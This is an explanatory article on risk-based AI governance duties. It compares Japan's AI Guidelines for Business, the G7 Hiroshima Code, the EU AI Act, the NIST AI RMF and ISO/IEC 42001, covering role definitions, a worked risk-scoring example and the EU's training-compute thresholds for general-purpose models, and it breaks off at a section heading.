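# Risk-based governance duties and policy disclosure for providers of advanced AI systems: Japan, the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

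## The four instruments and the terms they use

Risk-based governance duties for artificial intelligence (AI) are set out in laws, standards and official recommendations. They call on a company that builds or supplies AI systems to state in writing how it controls their risks, and to take stronger measures where the possible harm is more serious or more likely. Japan's request for such policies goes back to the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code that the Group of Seven (G7) governments issued on 30 October 2023. In the fifth of the code's eleven actions, the G7 calls on organisations to "develop, implement and disclose AI governance and risk management policies" and to ground them in a risk-based approach. Such a policy states who in the organisation is responsible for AI risk and how staff identify, assess,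 reduce and review the risks.

The G7 wrote the Code for developers of "advanced AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, including the leading generative systems and foundation models (large models that many products are built on). Endorsing it is voluntary. Japan has since written the Code's principles into national guidelines for business. For a company that sells across borders, the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 cover the same subject. A written policy on AI risk is recommended in Japan, legally required of some companies in the EU, suggested by the NIST framework and required for certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

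### Guidance, law, framework and standard

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first issued the *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024. The current version, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), dates from 31 March 2026. The ministries call it "non-binding soft law", meaning official guidance with no legal penalty for ignoring it. The guidelines cover every business that develops, provides or uses AI, including government bodies and municipalities. They exclude people who use AI outside business and firms that only supply data. The main part covers aims and principles, and a separate appendix covers practice, with checklists and example cases. Most of this guidance concerns AI of every kind. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lists only two portions under advanced systems: the chapter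 that reproduces the Hiroshima principles and the part on developers.

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in June 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It covers companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations that use AI systems in the EU. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and places extra duties on the most capable of them, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk".

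In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, to write a framework. NIST released *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0 is now under revision, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and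 inclusion, and to climate change. Citations of the framework should therefore specify the version.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation runs a process, and an outside auditor can certify the organisation against it. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023, after work in their joint subcommittee on AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products or services can adopt it. Certification covers how the organisation works (who leads, how it assesses risk, how it corrects faults), not whether a particular model is safe.

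### How the Japanese rules developed

Japan chose early to govern AI through guidance rather than statute. In April 2016 it proposed principles for AI research and development to the G7's ministers for information and communications technology at Takamatsu. In March 2019 a government council adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which are based on human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The communications ministry also issued separate guidelines on AI research and development and on AI use, and the economy ministry issued guidelines on corporate governance. The two ministries say they prefer soft law because legislation lags behind the technology, detailed obligations might inhibit innovation, and a country with a falling birth rate and a shrinking workforce has reason to want AI in use.

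The G7 came back to the subject because of generative AI. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit in May. In October the leaders issued the Code of Conduct and a set of Guiding Principles, whose eleven headings are the same as the Code's eleven actions. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework that contains both. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the framework as the first policy package on human-centred AI that the G7's leaders had agreed.

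The Code of October 2023 included no way to check whether anyone followed it, but in it the G7 promised to work on monitoring tools with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and others. According to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, G7 ministers gave the OECD the task in March 2024, twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft that summer, and the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Companies use it to report, voluntarily and publicly, how they carry out the Code's eleven actions.

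In the meantime, the two ministries had merged their three older guidelines into the *AI Guidelines for Business* of April 2024. The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) became law in June 2025 and took full effect that September. It sets national policy and allows the state only to investigate, guide and advise companies, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し* (2026). A government panel outlined a bill on 27 November 2026 that would add penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

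On 19 December 2025 the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 of the Act for everyone who researches, develops or uses AI. It is easy to confuse with the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which are not based on any such article. The ministries treat the business guidelines as a "living document" and revise them often. Version 1.2 changed some definitions that matter for any comparison. Yuka Minoda, a lawyer writing in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), says the changes include new passages on AI agents (systems that perceive their surroundings and act autonomously towards a goal), fuller advice on classifying uses of AI by level of risk, and a revised description of who counts as a developer.

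### Developer, provider and user

"Provider" is the term most likely to mislead a reader who moves between these texts. In the Japanese guidelines, an "AI developer" is a business that builds or trains AI models and systems. An "AI provider" builds an AI system into an application, product or business process and supplies the result to others. An "AI business user" uses such a system or service in its own business. In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer".

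Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software company builds its own branded assistant on the model, connects it to a bank's records, and sells it to the bank to help staff assess loan applications.

| | Japanese guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | AI developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Software company | AI provider | Provider of an AI system |
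| Bank | AI business user | Deployer |
| Loan applicant | Non-business user, outside the guidelines' scope | Affected person |

The EU term "provider" covers both the laboratory that trains a model and the software company that builds a system with it, each for what it puts on the market, while the Japanese term "AI provider" covers only the software company. For the most capable models, which carry the heaviest EU duties to write and file policies, the EU "provider" is normally the company that Japan calls an "AI developer". A compliance officer at the laboratory who looked up "AI provider" in the Japanese guidelines would land in Part 4, on integrating and supplying systems, and miss Part 3, where the ministries put the advice for companies that train models. Conversely, a Japanese software company that calls itself an "AI provider" might read the EU chapter on providers of general-purpose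 models and think it had to document the training of a model it had only licensed.

Brand names matter in the EU definition but hardly at all in the Japanese one. If the software company had only resold the laboratory's assistant under the laboratory's name, the EU AI Act would treat it as a distributor, with lighter duties.

Companies can also hold several roles at once. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot for business customers is both an AI developer and an AI provider in Japan. The software company is also both if it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the bank's data before delivery. Minoda notes that Version 1.2 expressly settles this case, and advises companies to work out their role from what they do with AI before they read the rest of the guidelines. Retrieving the bank's documents and feeding them to the model with each question does not count as training,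 because it does not change the model's parameters.

NIST uses the OECD's broad term "AI actors" for everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, and attaches no separate legal duties to the roles it covers. ISO and IEC define their terms in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 22989, where an "AI producer" designs and develops AI systems and an "AI provider" supplies products or services that use them. These terms are closer to Japan's usage than to the EU's.

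"Transparency" also has no fixed meaning, which affects what companies publish. The Japanese ministries use it for the disclosure of information in general, and say in a footnote that others use it differently. According to their summary, NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, and treats how and why the system reached a decision as separate questions. The EU AI Act links the word to traceability, explanation and making people aware that they are dealing with an AI. The ministries add that jurisdictions also differ over who must disclose what, and for what purpose. A company can therefore meet a "transparency" requirement by putting a notice on a chatbot, without publishing anything about how it manages risk.

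A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new term covers the same systems, and existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. NIST's topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. An American text on "SI risk" may therefore concern an ordinary AI system rather than the hypothetical intellect beyond human ability that "superintelligence" usually means.

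### Having, following, publishing and proving

People often conflate four separate facts when they say that a company "has a published safety policy". A company *has* a policy once its management has approved a document that assigns responsibility and sets out how to test for risk and respond to the results. It *follows* the policy when, for instance, staff hold back a release because the prescribed tests went badly. It *publishes* the policy when people outside the company can read it. It *proves* that it follows the policy when outsiders can check its conduct against the text, using records, test results or an audit.

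A company can publish a policy that its engineers have never read, or strictly follow one that it doesn't disclose. An auditor can certify a management system under ISO/IEC 42001 from internal documents, and the public may then see little more than the certificate. It therefore matters to whom a company discloses, because the public, regulators, customers and auditors each learn different things. A document filed with a regulator may never reach anyone else.

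The verbs in the fifth action, "develop", "implement" and "disclose", match the first three of these facts, but the action does not mention proof. Elsewhere in the Code, the G7 encourages organisations to set up self-assessment and keep documentation of their testing, but it asks for no outside check on whether they carry out their policies. The OECD reporting framework narrows the gap only a little, because it publishes the companies' own accounts of what they do.

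The Japanese ministries address the question more directly in their model of how a company should govern AI. A business first analyses its risks, sets goals through a policy, and builds and runs a management system to meet them. It explains the goals and its progress to outsiders, then monitors whether the system works and corrects it. But the business does the monitoring itself, and its findings can satisfy its own board without giving a customer or regulator anything to test. The ministries' advice on records is more useful to outsiders. They ask businesses to log, as far as is practicable, how they trained a model and how it reached its outputs, and to keep the documents available for a set period. An investigator could later check those records against the policy.

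## How safety measures are scaled to risk

A written policy on AI risk must set how much checking each system gets. If a provider tested a recipe assistant and a tool that ranks emergency patients equally thoroughly, it would either waste money on the first or endanger lives with the second. The *AI Guidelines for Business*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, recommend a risk-based approach. A business estimates how much harm its AI could do in the field where people will use it and how probable that harm is, then takes measures appropriate to the result.

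Japan's ministries worry about both too little protection and too much. Some uses of AI carry great risk to society, and public conflict over that risk can stop people from using AI at all. Too many precautions can also stop people from using AI, or cancel out the benefits of using it.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk levels*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, summarises the Act's approach as applying stricter rules to riskier applications. The instruments differ mainly in who estimates the risk. Legislators can estimate it once for whole classes of use. An organisation can decide how much risk it will bear and rank its systems against that limit, or it can repeatedly assess each system in its own setting.

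### Classes fixed by law

EU legislators did most of the risk estimation in advance. Under *Recital 26* of the AI Act, the rules should follow the "intensity and scope" of the risks. The legislators classified AI systems mostly by use rather than by technology, so the same language model can be part of a banned product, a heavily regulated one and one with hardly any rules.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices. The Commission's original proposal covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some kinds of social scoring and certain police uses of live biometric identification in public places. The final Act had a longer list, as *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts. The additions include emotion recognition at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The regulator's page on *Prohibited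 practices* (Bundesnetzagentur) calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether a practice is banned.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union added two more bans in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

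The new bans are unusual because they put a proportionality test in the AI Act's strictest risk class. The legal guide *Chapter II* describes Article 5 as prohibiting practices that no safeguard can make lawful. Under the new rules, however, the provider of a general image generator is in breach only if the banned images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them.

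High-risk uses are legal but bring extensive duties, which start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. A system can be high-risk under product law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in *Annex III*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The annex covers only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, it includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud.

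A listed use can still escape the class. Under *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on a decision. This exemption, in Article 6(3), is open to a system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
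- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, cannot qualify for the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system and show the reasoning to the authorities on request. The updated text in *Classification Rules for High-risk AI Systems* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change these provisions.

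The draft examples for *Employment* (European Commission) illustrate which hiring tools are high-risk. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they start from its ranking. Tools that schedule interviews or check whether a lawyer belongs to the bar are exempt. Some of the distinctions are thin. A tool that files CVs in a searchable database is exempt, but a single software update could make it high-risk by enabling it to search CV databases and produce a shortlist.

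Other uses trigger only a duty to inform. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of older systems had until 2 December to meet the marking duty. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) warned companies not to rely on this short delay. The duties can apply on top of the high-risk rules. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores them would be subject to both.

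Most applications fall into none of these classes. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, calls the remainder "minimal to no risk", and the Bundesnetzagentur's examples include spam filters and computer games. The Act requires little of the makers and business users of such applications beyond supporting staff AI literacy, a duty the Omnibus softened.

### Tolerance set by the organisation

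NIST's framework relies on risk tolerance rather than risk classes. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. Each organisation sets its own level, within any limits that the law or its industry imposes, and then ranks its risks so that the worst get attention and money first. NIST suggests a higher starting priority for systems that learn from sensitive personal data or whose outputs affect people.

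A risk tolerance is most useful when staff can test against it. An engineer can measure whether a tool wrongly rejects more than one qualified applicant in a thousand, but can't measure compliance with a policy that only says "We treat applicants fairly". Testing can't determine what the limit should be, so someone has to decide that one in a thousand is acceptable and one in a hundred is not, which means judging how much other people's losses matter.

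The Japanese ministries list avoidance, mitigation, transference and acceptance as the options for a risk that exceeds an organisation's tolerance. An organisation avoids a risk by dropping the product, and mitigates it by making the harm less likely or less severe. Transference, through insurance or a contract, changes who pays for the harm but doesn't make it less likely. The organisation then either accepts the remaining risk, called residual risk, or takes further measures.

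NIST does set one limit of its own, advising organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk if severe harm is already occurring, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present.

### Agile governance

The Japanese ministries want businesses to repeat a cycle of governance steps, from risk analysis to evaluation, instead of following fixed rules or procedures. They call this "agile governance". The *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) sets practical goals for each step.

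1. In its analysis, the business considers benefits as well as risks over the system's whole life, whether the public accepts this kind of use, how mature the technology is and how much AI expertise its own people have.
2. It decides whether to go ahead at all. If so, it chooses governance goals that fit the company's wider purpose.
3. Under the management system, staff measure how far each AI system departs from the goals and correct the gap, the people in charge get training, and the company prepares for incidents.
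4. In its evaluation, it considers outside opinions as well as its own findings.
5. After launch it repeats the analysis when conditions change, for example because of a new regulation, and revises the goals if necessary.

The cycle gives businesses more latitude than a legal risk class would. Japan's ministries tell businesses to consider the severity and probability of the risks and their own resource limits, so a small firm could justify doing less than a large one for the same system. EU law is stricter, because providers of high-risk systems may scale their quality management to their size but must still maintain the level of protection that the AI Act requires.

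Japan's standard for acceptable risk covers more than a company's own tolerance. The Japanese ministries define AI governance as managing risks "at levels acceptable to stakeholders", and they count anyone whom the use of AI might affect, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder. A rejected job applicant therefore has a say in principle, but the company only has to consider such opinions and decides for itself what stakeholders would accept.

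### A worked example

Suppose one company makes a recipe assistant, a tool that screens job applicants and a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department. A risk's score is its severity multiplied by its likelihood. The numbers in this example are invented. Severity runs from 1 (an annoyance) to 5 (a death). Likelihood runs from 1 (less than once in 100,000 uses) to 5 (more than once in 100), and each step is ten times as frequent as the last.

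| Tool | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant | Wrong quantity ruins a meal | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Recipe assistant | Missed allergen puts someone in hospital | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Applicant screening | Qualified person loses the chance of a job | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Patient triage | Urgent patient waits too long and dies | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The company accepts scores up to 5. It releases a tool that scores from 6 to 12 only with extra safeguards and a senior manager's approval, and it does not release a tool that scores above 12.

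| Tool | EU classes | The company's tolerance | Agile governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant | Tell users that it is an AI | Accept the risk and record the decision | Light check at launch, and another if users report allergen errors |
| Applicant screening | High-risk, under employment | Add safeguards and get approval | Test for bias on the employer's own applicants, and repeat as the applicants change |
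| Patient triage | High-risk, under emergency services | Hold back until the score falls | Trial with nurses, track waiting times and revise after every incident |

If a nurse checks every ranking and fatal errors fall to between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 uses, likelihood drops to 2 and the score to 10. The company can then release the triage tool with a manager's approval. The tool's EU class stays the same. The draft examples for *Essential Services* (European Commission) count tools that prioritise emergency patients as high-risk, and also a tool that only flags life-threatening calls and leaves the decision to a human call-taker. A triage tool that also makes diagnoses would probably be a medical device, and could be classed as high-risk through product law instead.

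The entries under agile governance depend on more than the scores. Three nurses at a hospital desk might catch nearly every bad ranking, while one nurse on a night shift at a clinic might not. The same tool could then need different measures in the two places, and neither a legal class nor a single company-wide score would show this.

### Hard cases

The company's scoring system underrates disasters. Its severity scale stops at 5, so thousands of deaths count the same as one. If an AI model might, very rarely, help someone build a biological weapon, the likelihood is 1 and the risk scores 5. That is only slightly higher than the score for a ruined meal, and the company's rule is to accept a risk with that score.

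A longer scale would help only partly. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing ten million people has the same expected toll as a product that reliably kills ten people a year. Few people would treat the two alike. Regulators can investigate the product's deaths and fix or ban it, but after the catastrophe it would be too late to correct the mistake. The catastrophe's expected toll could also change a hundredfold if the estimate of its tiny probability were wrong.

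Risk-based rules usually address improbable but severe harms with a severity floor, which requires a full review of any harm above a certain size, however unlikely it seems. The Hiroshima Code has a similar provision. It commits developers to devote attention, "as appropriate", to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city, and it sets no minimum probability for any of them. The EU has separate rules for the most capable models, which it identifies partly by the computing power used in training. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses both precaution and proportionality to explain the Act's pre-release controls. Precaution means acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete, but it needs some test of plausibility,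 because otherwise any imagined catastrophe could justify action.

Small harms to very many people cause the opposite problem, because the score understates them. A shopping assistant might steer 50 million users towards slightly worse deals, costing each of them €2 a year. Each user suffers only an annoyance, so severity is 1 and the score cannot exceed 5, even though the total loss is €100 million a year. A faulty tool that costs a hundred people €100,000 each would score far higher, although the total loss is only €10 million.

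The European Parliament's negotiating text for the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, included the ability to affect many people or a particular group in its definition of "significant risk". The final definition of risk, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, includes only probability and severity. The Commission does take the number of people affected into account when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that AI can damage societal interests as well as individual ones. The Japanese ministries cover some of these societal harms under "societal risks", such as filter bubbles, harm to democracy and the concentration of data and profits. They add that some of the risks in their table need a response from society as a whole, which seems right because a single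 company scoring its own product would rarely see them.

Nobody can estimate severity and likelihood "in the field of use" for a general model before its uses are known. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes classifying such systems by how the provider presents them. A system would count as high-risk if its manuals, contracts and advertising offer it for all kinds of purposes and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. Read literally, the draft would classify most all-purpose chatbots as high-risk unless their providers ruled out hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses throughout their materials. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

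The other option is to pass part of the assessment down the supply chain. The Japanese ministries ask developers to study possible impacts in advance as far as they can, and to tell the companies they supply which uses are safe. In the EU, a company that turns an ordinary system into a hiring tool takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. Both arrangements give the task to the company that knows how the system will be used. But that company may know very little about how the model behaves, so its estimate depends on the quality of the information the developer passes on.

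A company can also set its tolerance high. If the maker of the triage tool raised its release limit from 12 to 15, it could sell the tool without the nurse's check and still comply fully with its own policy. The only grounds for objecting would be outside law and NIST's advice on severe harm. The patients bear the risk but have no part in choosing the limit. The Japanese ministries warn that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts insufficient. That threat matters somewhat to a consumer brand, but much less to a company when the people at risk, such as patients or job applicants, are not its customers.

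Fixed risk classes offer the best protection because a company's appetite for risk doesn't affect whether its tool is on the list. Providers still have some discretion under the EU AI Act. They make the first judgement on whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, and they judge whether the residual risk of a high-risk system is acceptable. Where the law lets a company set its own risk tolerance, publishing that tolerance would at least let outsiders see and dispute it.

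### Objections to the approach

Some critics object to treating rights as one more quantity in a calculation. A woman whom the screening tool rejects because she is a woman has been wronged, however low the error rate and however much time the employer saves. An article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, announced in the University of Bamberg's *New journal article on the dangers of AI*, examines how far risk-based regulation can deal with harm to fundamental rights and how the definition of harm affects the regulation.

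Defenders of the risk-based approach can point to the bans, which prohibit some practices whatever a company's cost-benefit analysis shows. They can also say that a risk class determines how much checking a system needs, not whether its use is lawful. The Commission says in its draft guidelines that including a system among the examples doesn't make its use legal, because other legislation still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise notes that a practice outside the Article 5 bans may still break data protection law. The Japanese ministries treat respect for human rights as the foundation for the rest of their guidelines.

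This reply is convincing where discrimination and privacy laws are strong and people can enforce them, but weaker where the company's own score sheet is the only real check. The bans also involve some weighing, since the Parliament and Council defended the two they added as proportionate limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

Another objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Suppose the hospital tries the triage tool on 2,000 patients and sees no fatal error. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 2,000, or one in 670. That rate would give a likelihood of 4 and a score of 20, not the 15 the company had assumed. To show that the nurse's check brings the rate below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases in a row without a fatal error. Few companies could run such a trial before release,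 so the probability used to justify the release is largely a matter of opinion.

Fixed risk classes require less precise estimates of how often harm occurs. Legislators only had to conclude that hiring tools can do serious harm often enough to justify the duties, and providers do not have to prove an exact rate to know their class. Agile governance instead replaces early guesses with records from actual use. The ministries warn developers that output quality may change significantly after launch. Data on common harms, such as wrongful rejections, should arrive quickly, but there may be no data on very rare and very severe harms until a disaster happens, which is another reason for a severity floor.

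Fixed classes also become outdated. Legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024 without an explicit ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. They added one only after such tools had spread widely, and it took effect almost two and a half years after the original Act. Guidance can also come late. The Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), it opened the consultation on its draft only on 19 May.

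Lists can also cover too many systems. In the Omnibus, the legislators concluded that the original definition of "safety component" could make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The Commission reviews the Act's list of high-risk uses every year and can add or modify uses without new legislation. It can do so only within the eight existing areas, as the text of Article 7 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows. Adding a ninth area or a new ban requires another law. A company that practises agile governance could revise its measures within a week, but outsiders would find its next decision harder to predict. Under the Act, a start-up planning a hiring tool can read Annex III and expect to be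 in the high-risk class.

The rule on image generators combines a fixed ban with a changing standard for adequate safeguards. The legislators tied that standard to the state of the art, so providers will have to do more to comply as filtering and other protections improve, without another vote in Parliament.

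## Which systems count as advanced and which companies carry the duties

A list of uses can't identify the most capable general models, because people use them for almost everything. The G7 and the EU therefore identify them by how advanced they are, which the G7 describes in words and the EU defines with a numerical threshold. One company may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third sell a service built on it, so each also needs to know which duties fall on it.

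### Definitions without a number

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry took their definition of an "advanced AI system" from the Hiroshima Process. It defines advanced systems as the most advanced ones, which is close to circular. It sets no threshold for size, performance or number of users, and names no authority to settle doubtful cases.

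If a Japanese company's model is the best in the world at Japanese but trails American and Chinese models at most other tasks, the company could reasonably say that the model is advanced or that it isn't. A model that led the world two years ago is also hard to classify, because it is probably no longer among "the most advanced" even though its abilities haven't changed.

The G7's Hiroshima Process guiding principles "should apply to all AI actors, when and as applicable", so the boundary between advanced and other systems matters less than it otherwise would. The fifth principle calls for governance policies "in particular" from organisations that develop advanced systems, but a company unsure whether its systems count as advanced can't simply assume that the principle doesn't apply to it.

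A vague definition also has advantages. The ministries don't have to amend it each time the technology improves, and developers can't avoid it by staying just below a threshold. While the guidelines remain voluntary, a company that misjudges whether it is covered faces few consequences. Penalties would change that. The bill outlined in November 2026 would introduce tests of capability and of use within Japan.

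The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 apply to any organisation, however advanced its AI systems are, and neither has a separate tier for the most capable models. A leading laboratory and a maker of spam filters start from the same text, and what each does depends on its own risk assessments.

### The EU's compute test

The first of the EU AI Act's two steps is to decide whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because no regulator could list all those tasks, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.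 There are exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training compute was below the threshold.

The second step identifies models with systemic risk. A model meets the legal test if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is as relative as the G7's, but under Article 51 the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

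The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

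6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The first row below is an example from the Commission's guidelines, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The other rows are hypothetical.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below the EU's general-purpose line |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk |
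| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above the EU's systemic-risk line, below the 10^26 line in California's law |
| 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above both |

The formula can overstate or understate a model's training compute. It overstates compute if all parameters are counted for a model that uses only some of them for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. The formula understates compute when a model is trained further after its main run, because the Act counts cumulative compute, including later training before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts later training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. At that share, a model whose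 main run took 9 × 10^24 operations would total about 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

A developer can check the result against its hardware use. For example, 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 65 days, also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so arguing doesn't delay them.

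According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

### What compute misses

Compute has practical advantages as a test because developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing a company's secrets. It also rises with cost, so the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. Erben and colleagues conclude that other measures do worse on these points. They also find that compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task, which is a serious limitation when the worry is one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

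The best-known gap in a compute threshold is that training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, developers could match a 2023 model that took 10^25 operations with about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the EU threshold. Leading companies have tended to use such savings to train larger models, so the threshold still covers them. It is much less likely to cover companies that reach the same abilities a few years later with far less compute.

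Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a quicker way to the same result. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines under which a distilled model's compute total must include the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A laboratory that distils its own model can easily do this, but a company that distils a competitor's closed model may not know what figure to add.

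The count also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions after release. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models get better results by using more computing on each question. A provider could give a released model a hundred times more computing per question without changing its training total.

Regulators also rely heavily on the companies' own compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size and data, and that officials investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They doubt that full verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

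The Commission could cover most of these gaps by designating models, but officials must first notice a model and build a case, while the presumption is automatic. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that another Joint Research Centre study proposes adding a model's number of users as an indicator. That would help with efficient models that are widely used, but not with a dangerous model that has few users.

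### Pressure to move the EU threshold

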